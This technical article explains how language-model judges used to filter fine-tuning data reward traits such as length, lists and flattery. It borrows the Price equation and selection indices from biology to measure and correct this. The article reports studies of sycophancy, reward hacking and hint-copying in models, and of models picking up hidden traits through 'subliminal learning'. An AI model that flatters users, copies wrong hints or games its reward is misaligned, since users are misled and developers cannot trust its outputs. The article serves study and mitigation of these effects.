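| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their results on the benchmark RewardBench stayed about the same. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so reducing their preference for these traits may have made them slightly worse. Developers need to know how much people value a trait before they try to remove a judge's preference for it.

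### The preferences depend on the judge

Researchers discuss length bias most, but not every judge has it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of four open models with those of 102 researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The answers contained citations. Hou and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each trait changed an answer's chance of winning, with the other traits held constant.

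Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, had almost no such preference. People slightly preferred shorter answers, but the effect was not statistically significant. Skywork was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when it had one standard deviation more citations relative to its rival. People were 3.5 points less likely to choose it, and citations had no significant effect on Gemma's or Qwen's choices. A team that switched from Gemma to Skywork to avoid long answers would end up selecting answers with fewer citations.

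All four judges favoured answers that cited a wider variety of sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for people. The judges could not open the sources, so they were rewarding the appearance of broad research. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction meant to counter length bias, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

When a judge strongly prefers long answers, the main reason may be that they usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* after having an early version of GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won, and so did answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Asking GPT-4 for detailed,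 relevant and logical answers raised its win rate on the main test set from 50% to 70%.

This seems to conflict with the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models often preferred lengthened answers that people disliked. But the judges were different, and so was the method of lengthening. A rewrite that pads an answer while staying on topic is harder to spot than a block of text pasted three times. Whether a judge rewards length or information also matters less for a filter than it might seem. Even if the judge rewards only information, the kept answers will be longer on average as long as informative answers tend to be longer.

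Some of a judge's preferences depend on its instructions as well as the model. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score responses from 1 to 5, then score them again with the descriptions of the five scores listed in reverse order. Depending on the dataset, this changed 20–24% of the scores from GPT-4o, the most stable judge, and 32–46% of those from the small Qwen3-8B, the least stable. The average change was 0.2 to 0.5 points, which is enough to replace many of the kept examples because most filters cut near the top of a short scale. The temperature was zero, so repeated scoring with the same prompt would have revealed little of the problem.

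Adding a model answer marked as a 5 changed even more of the scores (35–49%), but those changes are harder to interpret as bias because a model answer also shows the judge what a correct response contains.

### When the judge scores its own writing

Li and colleagues list self-preference, in which a judge scores its own text too highly, among the known biases of language models. They reduced the risk in their experiments by choosing judges that had not written any of the responses, but they did not measure the size of the bias. In the LLM-jp filter, by contrast, the judge mostly rated its own responses.

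The effect of the bonus depends on which models wrote the pool. If the judge's own model wrote every response and each gets the same bonus, the top 20% doesn't change, just as it wouldn't with a uniformly lenient judge. In a mixed pool, the bonus changes which responses are selected. Suppose the judge's model wrote half of the responses and an equally good model wrote the rest. A bonus of half a standard deviation would raise the share of the top 20% written by the judge's model from a half to two thirds.

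The bonus may also depend on the text rather than on who wrote it. A judge that rewards the features of typical machine writing will favour any response that has them, including one written by a person. Bharadwaj and colleagues found some evidence for this. They studied five traits that they chose as typical of language models, and the judges favoured most of these traits more than people did.

Developers can test for self-preference by collecting careful quality labels for responses from several writers. If the judge scores its own model's responses higher than other responses with the same label, that is evidence of self-preference, although differences in style between the writers could also explain it. Rewriting tests can help separate the two explanations.

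### Compare the kept examples with the pool

An audit starts by listing traits and measuring each one. A program can count words, lists, headings, citations and apologies across the whole pool. People or a classifier must identify flattery, vagueness and jargon, usually in a random sample. If the classifier is a language model, it should be a different model from the judge, because how the judge classifies flattery may be part of the problem.

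For each trait, the developers subtract the pool's average from the kept examples' average and divide by the pool's standard deviation. This standardised difference lets them compare a change in word count with a change in the number of lists. With 500 kept examples and 500 from the pool, its standard error is about 0.06. Comparing kept with dropped examples instead gives a larger difference (1.25 times as large when the filter keeps 20%), so a report should state which comparison it uses.

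Long-tailed traits such as word count are best put on a logarithmic scale first, or a few extreme values will dominate the average. If the filter keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, the developers should also subtract the prompt's average for the trait from each response's value. Otherwise differences between prompts, such as whether they ask for a poem or a proof, can hide differences between responses to the same prompt.

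### Separate rewarded traits from those that ride along

A standardised difference doesn't show which traits affect the score. Suppose the invented judge's stable bias consists entirely of extra marks for length, and the length of a response has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of lists in it. The filter will then raise length by 0.63 standard deviations and lists by 0.31, even though lists don't affect the score.

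Evolutionary biologists have the same problem when they want to know which traits helped animals survive. In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a solution that uses a regression to predict survival from all the measured traits together. Each trait's coefficient, called its selection gradient, estimates its effect on survival while the other traits stay the same. Svensson (2023) writes in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that their solution started "a cottage industry of field studies".

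Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, a set of lecture notes, gives the calculation. If s is the list of selection differentials and P the matrix of variances and covariances between the traits, the gradients are

β = P⁻¹s.

Read in the other direction, this says that each trait's differential is the sum of its own direct effect and the effects that reach it through correlated traits. For two traits in standard deviations, with correlation c, it becomes

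s₁ = β₁ + c · β₂.

Holsinger illustrates the method with 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. The gradient for thorax size was +0.58, with a standard error of 0.19, so a larger thorax seemed to help a bug survive. Comparing only the averages would give the wrong sign, because the living bugs had thoraxes 0.06 standard deviations smaller on average. Bugs with large thoraxes usually had large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and large wings were a serious disadvantage, with a gradient of −0.74. The wings therefore contributed 0.71 × −0.74, or −0.53, to the difference in thorax size, which nearly cancelled the direct effect.

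In a filter, the outcome equivalent to survival is being kept. Developers can also use the score itself as the outcome, which is usually more precise because it distinguishes a narrow miss from a terrible response. If the relations are linear, multiplying the resulting coefficients by i/σ(J) converts them to gradients.

They should include quality among the traits whenever they have careful labels. Suppose that some responses in the invented pool contain worked examples and that this correlates with quality at 0.4, but not with length or lists. The audit would give these results, in standard deviations:

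| Trait | Difference from the pool | Gradient without quality labels | Gradient with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lists | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Worked examples | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.89 | not measured | 0.89 |

Once the regression includes length, lists no longer predict which answers the judge keeps. Worked examples still do until the regression includes quality, because the judge keeps those answers for being better. Without quality labels, worked examples would look like a second bias, and developers might remove something useful. If the labels contain errors, the regression will still attribute part of the effect of quality to worked examples.

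A trait with a gradient of zero can still matter. Lists still become more common in the training set, and the model is trained on them regardless of why they are there. The gradient helps with choosing a remedy. In this example, reducing the judge's preference for length would also limit the increase in lists, whereas telling the judge to ignore lists would have no effect.

When two traits nearly always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects, and the gradients become very uncertain. Hou and colleagues checked for this before interpreting their results. If the regression omits an important trait, it assigns that trait's effect to whichever measured traits accompany it. No regression on an existing pool can rule this out.

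### Rewrite responses to test for cause

For the few traits with large gradients, developers can follow Bharadwaj and colleagues and vary the trait themselves. They take a random sample of responses from the pool, rewrite each one to add the trait, rewrite that version to remove it, and have the judge score both rewrites.

If length causes the bias in the invented pool, making a response one standard deviation longer should raise its score by 0.45 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. Adding lists without adding length should not change the score. Scoring 100 pairs once each would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.45 from no effect. An effect much smaller than the regression predicted would suggest that an unmeasured trait is responsible.

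It is difficult to rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions stress hormones, so it adds claims as well as words. People should therefore compare some of the pairs too. If they also prefer the rewritten version, the judge may be responding to a real improvement.

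### Look for a narrower range of styles

A filter can make responses more alike without changing any average, an effect biologists call stabilising selection. Suppose the judge scores moderately formal responses highest and marks down casual or stiff ones. The filter will remove both extremes and much of the variety with them. Average formality stays the same, so a table of standardised differences shows no difference.

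Some narrowing also occurs when a judge simply prefers more of a trait. If trait and score are normally distributed, the variance of the trait among the kept examples is its variance in the pool times

1 − i(i − x) · r²,

where x is the cutoff in standard deviations and r is the trait's correlation with the score. For the top 20%, i(i − x) is 0.78. If length accounts for 20% of the variance in the invented judge's scores, its own variance falls by 16%. Averaging four scorings raises length's share of the variance to 29%, and its variance then falls by 22%.

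Stabilising selection of the same strength has a much larger effect. Suppose the invented judge has no preference for length, and its only stable bias is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from average formality. Keeping the top 20% would then cut the variance of formality by about half.

Developers can detect this by reporting each trait's standard deviation in the kept set alongside its average. They can also add the square of each trait to the regression. If the judge penalises both extremes, the coefficient of the square will be negative. For variety that no single trait captures, they can count the different opening phrases or layouts. These counts depend on the number of examples, so developers should compare the kept set with a random sample of the same size from the pool.

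Some loss of variation is desirable, since removing garbled and half-finished responses also makes a dataset more uniform. To find out what kind of variation was lost, developers can read some of the dropped examples that were labelled high quality. If many of them are unusually short, informal or oddly organised, the filter is removing good answers for their style.

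## Check which selected traits the trained model takes on

Comparing the kept examples with the pool shows developers what they will train on, but not what the model will learn. A model might closely copy the length of its training answers but gain little of their accuracy, or do the opposite. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, has one term for the change that comes from choosing examples and another for the change that comes afterwards.

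### The Price equation for a cut

Suppose a pool has N examples, and z is the value of some trait in each, such as its length in words. Before the cut, every example has weight 1/N. Let w be an example's weight after the cut divided by its weight before. The weights add up to 1 both before and after the cut, so w averages 1 over the pool.

Now let z′ be the value of the trait after training, measured in the model's own answer to the same prompt, and let Δz be z′ − z. If E stands for an average over the pool, the trait's average is E(z) at the start and E(wz′) at the end. The change is therefore

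change = E(wz′) − E(z)

= E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz)

= Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The last step holds because Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) and E(w) = 1. Biologists call Cov(w, z) the selection term and E(wΔz) the transmission term. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives a similar derivation and points out that it assumes nothing about the values or how they change. The equation only divides a change into two parts, so it is always true but predicts nothing by itself.

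If the developers keep K examples, w is N/K for each of those and 0 for all the others. E(wz) is then simply the average of the kept examples, which gives

Cov(w, z) = kept mean − pool mean.

This is the selection differential, and it is exact. Predicting it from the selection intensity required normally distributed scores and a trait that rises linearly with the score. Once developers have made the cut, they can subtract the trait's average before the cut from its average after, whatever the shape of the distributions and however many scores tie. If they repeat some examples during training, they have to count the copies in w.

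For example, five answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 words average 400 words. If the cut keeps the answers with 300 and 1,000 words, w is 2.5 for those two and 0 for the other three. The kept answers average 650 words, so the selection term is 650 − 400, or 250 words. Any change in length from training belongs to the transmission term.

### How to measure transmission

The transmission term is an amount, in this case a number of words. It includes changes that have nothing to do with the filter, because a model fine-tuned on any part of the pool will write somewhat differently from its training data. To measure transmission as a fraction that leaves those changes out, developers compare the filtered model with the baseline model trained on a random sample. Both models answer the same new prompts, and

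transmission = (trait in filtered model − trait in random model)/(kept mean − pool mean).

Suppose a large pool has the same averages as the five answers, 400 words before the cut and 650 after it. The model trained on the kept answers writes 550 words on average, and the model trained on the random sample writes 380. Transmission is then 170/250, or 0.68. Both models write shorter answers than the ones they were trained on, the first by 100 words and the second by 20. If both had fallen short by the same amount, transmission would have been 1.

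Different transmission for different traits can reverse what a filter seems to do. In the invented pool, let quality mean correctness, and let the judge's stable bias be a preference for length. Assume that transmission is 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for length. Keeping the top 20% then has these effects, in standard deviations of each trait:

| Trait | Rise in the training data | Transmission | Rise in the model |
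|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.57 |

The filter selects mainly for correctness, but training changes the length of the model's responses about twice as much as their correctness. A stricter cutoff or more scores per example wouldn't change that ratio, so the developers would have to weaken the selection for length or find a better way to teach correctness.

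The precision of the measurement depends on how far the filter moved the trait. If each model answers 500 new prompts once, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.06 standard deviations. For length, dividing by the differential of 0.63 gives a standard error of 0.10 in transmission, which is good enough. For a trait with a differential of 0.05, the standard error would be more than 1 and the ratio would be meaningless, so it is better to report the plain difference between the two models. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ, and more test prompts can't average that out, so developers need several training runs of each kind.

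### Traits that selection favours but does not change

Red deer stags on the Scottish island of Rum father more calves if they have larger antlers, and antler size is partly heritable. The breeder's equation predicts that antlers should have grown over the generations, but they didn't. The likely reason is that well-fed stags grow larger antlers and also father more calves, but the calves don't inherit the good feeding. In 2010, Michael Morrissey and colleagues warned that the breeder's equation can fail like this whenever something unmeasured affects both the trait and breeding success. They recommended directly estimating how the inherited part of a trait varies with breeding success, using a relative of the Price equation.

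In a training pool, the prompt can have the same effect as the food. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and get 100-word answers, and the other half are hard and get 300-word answers, for an average of 200 words. The judge scores answers to easy prompts higher, so they make up 80% of the kept examples. The kept answers average 140 words, so the differential is −60 words. But a model that learns perfectly from this data will write 100 words for an easy prompt and 300 for a hard one. On an even mix of new prompts it will average 200 words, the same as a model trained on a random sample, so transmission is zero.

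The same thing can happen to quality. In the version of the invented pool with five responses to each prompt, half of the 0.56 gain in quality came from keeping prompts whose responses were better on average. If those responses were better only because the prompts were easier, even a model that learned everything it could from them would improve by only 0.28, and the transmission of quality would be 0.5.

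Developers can reduce this problem by comparing kept examples with others that answer the same prompt or type of prompt. If a differential disappears in this comparison, it came from the mix of prompts and probably won't change the model's style much. The problem doesn't arise with a filter that keeps the best response to every prompt, because the mix stays the same.

### Following traits through reinforcement learning

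Soubki and colleagues applied the Price equation to a model's own answers during reinforcement learning. Their w is the probability that the model gives a certain answer after a training step, divided by the probability before it. For a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, the transmission term is zero because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The covariance therefore accounts for the whole change. In this setup, w already includes what the model has learned, whereas for a filter it depends only on which examples developers keep.

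The researchers trained the models with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. They first used an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended only on an answer's quality, but some answers also had a trait correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

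In their main test of visible behaviour, Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt contained a hint, such as "My guess is B", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained a control model without hints. They did three runs in each condition.

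They then gave the models 512 new problems, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. On this scale, 0 means the hint has no effect and 1 means the model always copies it. When hints had been right half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs. When they had been right 75% or 90% of the time, this happened in two of the three. In the control runs and the runs where hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, hints had almost no effect by the end. The change given by the Price equation, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

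The model could earn the reward by doing the arithmetic or, when most hints were right, by copying the hints. Which of these it learned varied between runs with the same reward and hint reliability. So a developer who knew only the correlation between hints and correct answers would not have known what a particular model would learn.

The other main experiment followed traits inside a model with 2 billion parameters as it trained on school mathematics problems. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Of the 15 features they tracked, five were positively correlated with correct answers, five were negatively correlated, and five were uncorrelated. They trained only the model's later layers, so that the same text always produced the same feature values. The positively correlated features generally increased and the negatively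 correlated ones decreased, mostly within the first three to five of 20 steps, while correctness continued to improve after that. For the ten correlated features, the predicted and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

When all the layers could change, the transmission term was no longer zero. On average, its size was 55% of the total change for features with a positive correlation and 2% for those with a negative one. One feature moved against selection. Over the first three steps, answers with more of it became more probable, which alone would have raised its average by about 0.10. But the model also began to activate the feature less strongly on the same text, which lowered the average by about 0.15. The feature declined in all three runs, and fresh samples confirmed both effects.

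The Price equation is true by definition, so the correlation of 0.98 mainly shows that a few hundred sampled answers are enough to estimate its terms. Calculating w requires the model from after the training step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. Because their models were small and trained by reinforcement learning, the experiments don't give a transmission value that a developer could use for a filter. They do show that a model can pick up a habit that nobody rewarded.

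### Fine-tuning on the answers a reward model prefers

An experiment by Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, comes closer to judge filtering. They started by fine-tuning open models to have one of four faults:

- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem
- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded
- emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice
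- reliance on spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambiance

Each faulty model then wrote several answers to every prompt, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned it on the answer that a Skywork reward model scored highest for each prompt. They did this with four models and five random seeds, for 20 runs per fault. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on one unselected answer per prompt.

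| Fault | Runs in which it fell, with selection | Average change, with selection | Runs in which it fell, control | Average change, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 points | 6 of 20 | −0.7 points |
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 points | 14 of 20 | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 points | 16 of 20 | −0.8 points |
| Spurious correlations | 8 of 20 | +1.7 points | 8 of 20 | +1.2 points |

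The control reduced reward hacking about as much as the reward model did, so the likely cause is fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Without the control, the reduction would have looked like an effect of the reward model. Sycophancy is the only fault for which selection seems to have mattered, and the evidence for that is modest, because chance could easily produce the difference between 2 and 6 runs out of 20. The control also always used the model's most probable answer, whereas the reward model selected from several sampled ones, which may have had its own effect.

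The starting model may matter more than the filter. Africa and Mani also tested five other methods of producing training answers, most of which relied on the model's own scores or revisions. Averaged over these methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Developers therefore can't assume that another model will take on a trait to the same extent.

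Africa and Mani also prove a result about the selection term. If a fault becomes more common as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes the fault more common in the training data, and choosing from more answers never weakens the effect. When they checked several scoring methods, however, the fault's frequency usually differed by less than 10 points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, yet the trained models still changed considerably. In a test on reward hacking with three methods, choosing from 16 candidates reduced the fault less than using a single candidate. They conclude that most of the change came from how the training answers as a whole differed from the model's usual output, rather than from which candidates the scores picked. They report how much the models changed after the reward model's selection, but not how common sycophancy was among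 the answers it chose, so their results don't give a value for transmission.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested whether biased answers make worse training data even when they score well. They had GPT-4o rewrite good answers to 50 questions to add a feature such as padding, emotional language or an appeal to authority. They kept a rewrite only if a GPT-4o judge still gave it at least 9 out of 10. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either the clean or the biased answers, in some cases mixed with 1,000 examples from Alpaca. Two judges scored the resulting models' answers to 92 other questions:

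| Training data | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |

GPT-4o clearly favoured the model trained on 50 clean answers over the one trained on 50 biased answers, while JudgeLM, a smaller model trained for judging, slightly favoured the one trained on biased answers. The difference almost disappeared when the 50 answers were a small part of a larger set. On two benchmarks of harder questions, both judges gave the model trained on 50 clean answers the higher score.

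Gao and colleagues write that the model learned to imitate the biased answers, but they report only scores, not how often its answers contained padding or appeals to authority. JudgeLM's preference could be due to chance, or the model could have picked up a style that JudgeLM scores highly. Developers should measure the trait itself in the model's answers, because a score also depends on other features of the answers.

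### Whether models learn style more easily than facts

Developers commonly believe that fine-tuning is good at teaching style and bad at teaching knowledge. If that is right, length and tone will tend to have higher transmission than correctness, as in the invented example. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. The researchers rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and sycophantic, and fine-tuned a separate model on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another language model matched the fine-tuned models' answers to the right tones 96.3% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended, and it answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

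This comparison exaggerates the difference between style and facts. Every example repeated the same tone, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The models also learned and showed tone in the same format, conversations, but had to use facts from articles to answer questions. Zhao and colleagues varied these conditions separately in about 4,000 further experiments. Whether the information was about the real world or a persona for the model to adopt made little difference. Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles, and numbers were harder to teach than categories. The models were also poor at multi-step reasoning with what they had learned.

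Fine-tuning data for an assistant already consists of prompts and responses, so its format does not hinder the transmission of correctness. However, a correct answer about tax law does little to help a model answer a question about chemistry, while a long answer on either subject teaches it to write long answers. Length will therefore probably have higher transmission than factual correctness on new questions. This is an inference from the results of Zhao and colleagues, who did not filter any data.

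Other research supports this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of words that affect style, and that trying to force new knowledge into a model at this stage can make it invent more facts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that a simple component of what models gain from alignment training mostly affected words that organise an answer.

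But style can also affect correctness. In an example from the same paper, the base model answered directly and was sometimes wrong. Adding the stylistic component led it to begin with "To find" and work through the problem in steps, which gave better answers. A filter that selects worked solutions could similarly improve a model's accuracy without teaching it new facts. Developers who treat every format change as an unwanted side effect might remove some of this improvement.

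### Traits that leave no visible mark on the data

A model can also take on a trait that nobody could find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, also began to name cats as its favourite animal. An audit would have found no mention of cats in either the kept examples or the pool.

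Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on details of the training. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 number sequences from a model that they had told to love a certain animal. For wolves, the results were as follows:

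| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 2 | 1.0% |
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 32 | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 256 | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 32 | 12.9% |
| One that names ChatGPT | The same | 8 | 97.9% |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The best rank varied between animals, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. They saw it in a Gemma model but not in Llama 3.1. Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning in their experiments but left it out because they couldn't produce it reliably.

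Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait. It is probably a minor risk for most filters, but a judge that reads only the text could not remove it from a pool written by a model with an unwanted trait. The results also suggest that, for ordinary traits, a pilot using LoRA may wrongly predict what a model will learn when all its weights are fine-tuned, and a test without a system prompt may miss a habit that appears with one. Developers should therefore train both models in the comparison with the method planned for the final model, and test them both without a system prompt and with the ones users will encounter.

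### Predicting changes before training

Measuring transmission requires at least two fine-tuned models, so predicting it from the data alone would save a lot of work. One approach uses persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2025 and reported that measuring training data along these directions helped predict which traits fine-tuning would change. A filter's developers could compare the kept examples with a random sample along these directions before training on either.

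*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason why this might work. Persona vectors for four traits, extracted from early versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, still changed how strongly the finished model expressed those traits when added to its activity. The directions therefore exist before fine-tuning, and later training seems mainly to strengthen or weaken them. If so, a filter could make a model more sycophantic without teaching it anything new. But the experiment shows only that adding a vector can change a trait, not that fine-tuning on filtered data does the same.

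*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate vector for each trait. It summarises a whole training set as a pattern of internal activity, adds this pattern to the untrained model's activity while the model answers test prompts, and counts how often unwanted behaviour appears. The size of the predicted change depends on how strongly the user chooses to add the pattern, so the method may be more useful for identifying which traits to watch than for estimating how much the model will take them on. Developers could use it to compare several cuts, then train and test models only for the most promising ones.

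## Change the score or the cut to reduce unwanted traits

If a filter selects for long or flattering answers and the model learns to write them, developers can correct the scores or change the rule for keeping examples. Breeders face a similar problem, because a cow that gives a lot of milk may also be lame or infertile. One solution is a selection index, which combines several measurements into one number so that breeders can keep the plants or animals with the highest values. H. Fairfield Smith proposed it for plants in 1936, and L. N. Hazel extended it to animals in 1943.

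### How the index weights its measurements

The index is a weighted sum, I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x is one measurement. The weights that make it correlate most closely with an animal's overall merit are

b = P⁻¹Ga.

- a lists what one unit of improvement in each trait is worth, such as the price of a kilogram of milk.
- G holds the genetic variances and covariances of the traits, so Ga gives the covariance of each measurement with overall merit.
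- P holds the variances and covariances of the measurements. Its inverse, P⁻¹, keeps two overlapping measurements from counting the same information twice.

Developers who want to select only for quality can replace Ga with each measurement's covariance with quality. The formula then gives the same weights as a regression of careful quality labels on the measurements.

In the invented pool, let the two measurements be the judge's score and the length of the response, and let length account for all of the stable bias. With length in standard deviations, its covariance with the score is 0.447, the square root of 0.20. The score has a covariance of 0.40 with quality, and length has none. The weights come out at 0.50 for the score and −0.22 for length, which ranks the examples in the same order as

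score − 0.447 × length.

Length gets a weight although it is unrelated to quality, because it accounts for part of the judge's error. Subtracting length's contribution from the score leaves only quality and noise, with a variance of 0.40 each. The score's correlation with quality rises from 0.63 to 0.71. Keeping the top 20% then raises average quality by 0.99 standard deviations instead of 0.89, and average length stays the same. With 200 labelled examples, the length weight of −0.22 would have a standard error of about 0.04.

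Breeders can often use economic values as the index weights instead of calculating the weights. In an example from Céron-Rojas and Crossa's *Linear Selection Indices in Modern Plant Breeding* (2018), an index weighted this way correlated with merit at 0.875, compared with 0.894 for the calculated index. This shortcut doesn't help against a judge's bias toward length, because length has no value of its own and would get a weight of zero.

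### What it costs to hold a trait still

Breeders sometimes want a trait to stay exactly where it is, such as the size of an egg. Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog published a restricted index for this in 1959. It has the highest correlation with merit among all indices that leave the chosen trait unchanged. For a single trait, its weights are

b − P⁻¹c · (c′b)/(c′P⁻¹c),

where c lists the covariances of the measurements with that trait and c′ is the same list written as a row. The term c′b is proportional to the change that the ordinary index would cause in the trait, and the subtraction cancels it.

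With one score and one measured trait, the restricted index ranks examples by how far they lie above a straight line fitted to score against length. The restricted and ordinary indices are identical in the invented pool so far, but they differ once good answers tend to be longer. The judge still adds 0.447 to the score for each standard deviation of length. The table shows the gain in quality for the top 20%, with the change in length in parentheses, both in standard deviations.

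| Correlation between quality and length | Judge's score | Best index | Length held still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 (+0.63) | 0.99 (0) | 0.99 (0) |
| 0.3 | 0.99 (+0.82) | 1.01 (+0.58) | 0.92 (0) |
| 0.5 | 1.06 (+0.94) | 1.06 (+0.93) | 0.79 (0) |

When length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the judge's bonus for length happens to be about right, because length is a useful sign of quality. Keeping length unchanged would lose a quarter of the gain in quality. Developers could instead subtract only the judge's 0.447 bonus for length, which they can estimate by rewriting responses to different lengths. That would raise quality by 0.99 and length by 0.49. The remaining rise in length comes from good answers being longer, and developers may not want to prevent it.

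Holding a trait still can reduce the total gain much more in breeding, where that trait may itself be valuable. Céron-Rojas and Crossa simulated seven rounds of selection on four traits, keeping 10% each time. The average gain in merit per round was 14.19 with no restriction, and 6.76, 5.30 and 3.70 with one, two and three traits held still. Most of the first drop was the loss of the first trait's own contribution, which had been 6.85 of the 14.19. The contribution from the other three traits fell by only about 8%, from 7.35 to 6.76. In a filter, length isn't part of what developers want to improve, so only the smaller kind of loss, in the other traits, applies.

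### Separate minimum standards

The LLM-jp and *LegalOne* filters set a minimum score for each criterion instead of using an index. In *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, Young (1961) calculated how these two methods compare when selecting animals. With two uncorrelated, equally important traits and 20% of the animals kept, selection by an index gains 12% more than selection by the best pair of minimum standards. The advantage falls to 8% if one trait is twice as important as the other, and to 5% if it is three times as important.

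The advantage grows with the number of traits. For five equally important, uncorrelated criteria, the same theory gives an advantage of 36%. The LLM-jp rule also uses five criteria, but the actual advantage is probably much smaller because a judge that scores a response high on one criterion tends to score it high on the others. For two traits with a correlation of 0.5, Young found an advantage of only 3% when breeders keep a tenth of the animals.

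These calculations assume that an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, which often isn't true. Clear prose doesn't make a wrong dosage in a medical answer acceptable. It therefore makes sense to set minimums for correctness and safety, and to use an index for the other traits.

### Adjust scores for length or cut within length bands

A correction has to match the comparison the filter makes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Over five reward models, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on one set of prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) explains that a correction learned across prompts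 may not fit the responses to any one prompt. Developers who keep the best response to each prompt should therefore subtract the prompt's average from both score and length before they fit the curve.

A correction can also overshoot. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning reward that favoured short answers. Without correction, the model's answers became 35.2% shorter during training. One partial correction made them 4.2% shorter, another made them 12.8% longer, and the full correction made them 33.6% longer. Trying several strengths is easy with a filter, because developers can compare the kept examples with the pool each time without training anything.

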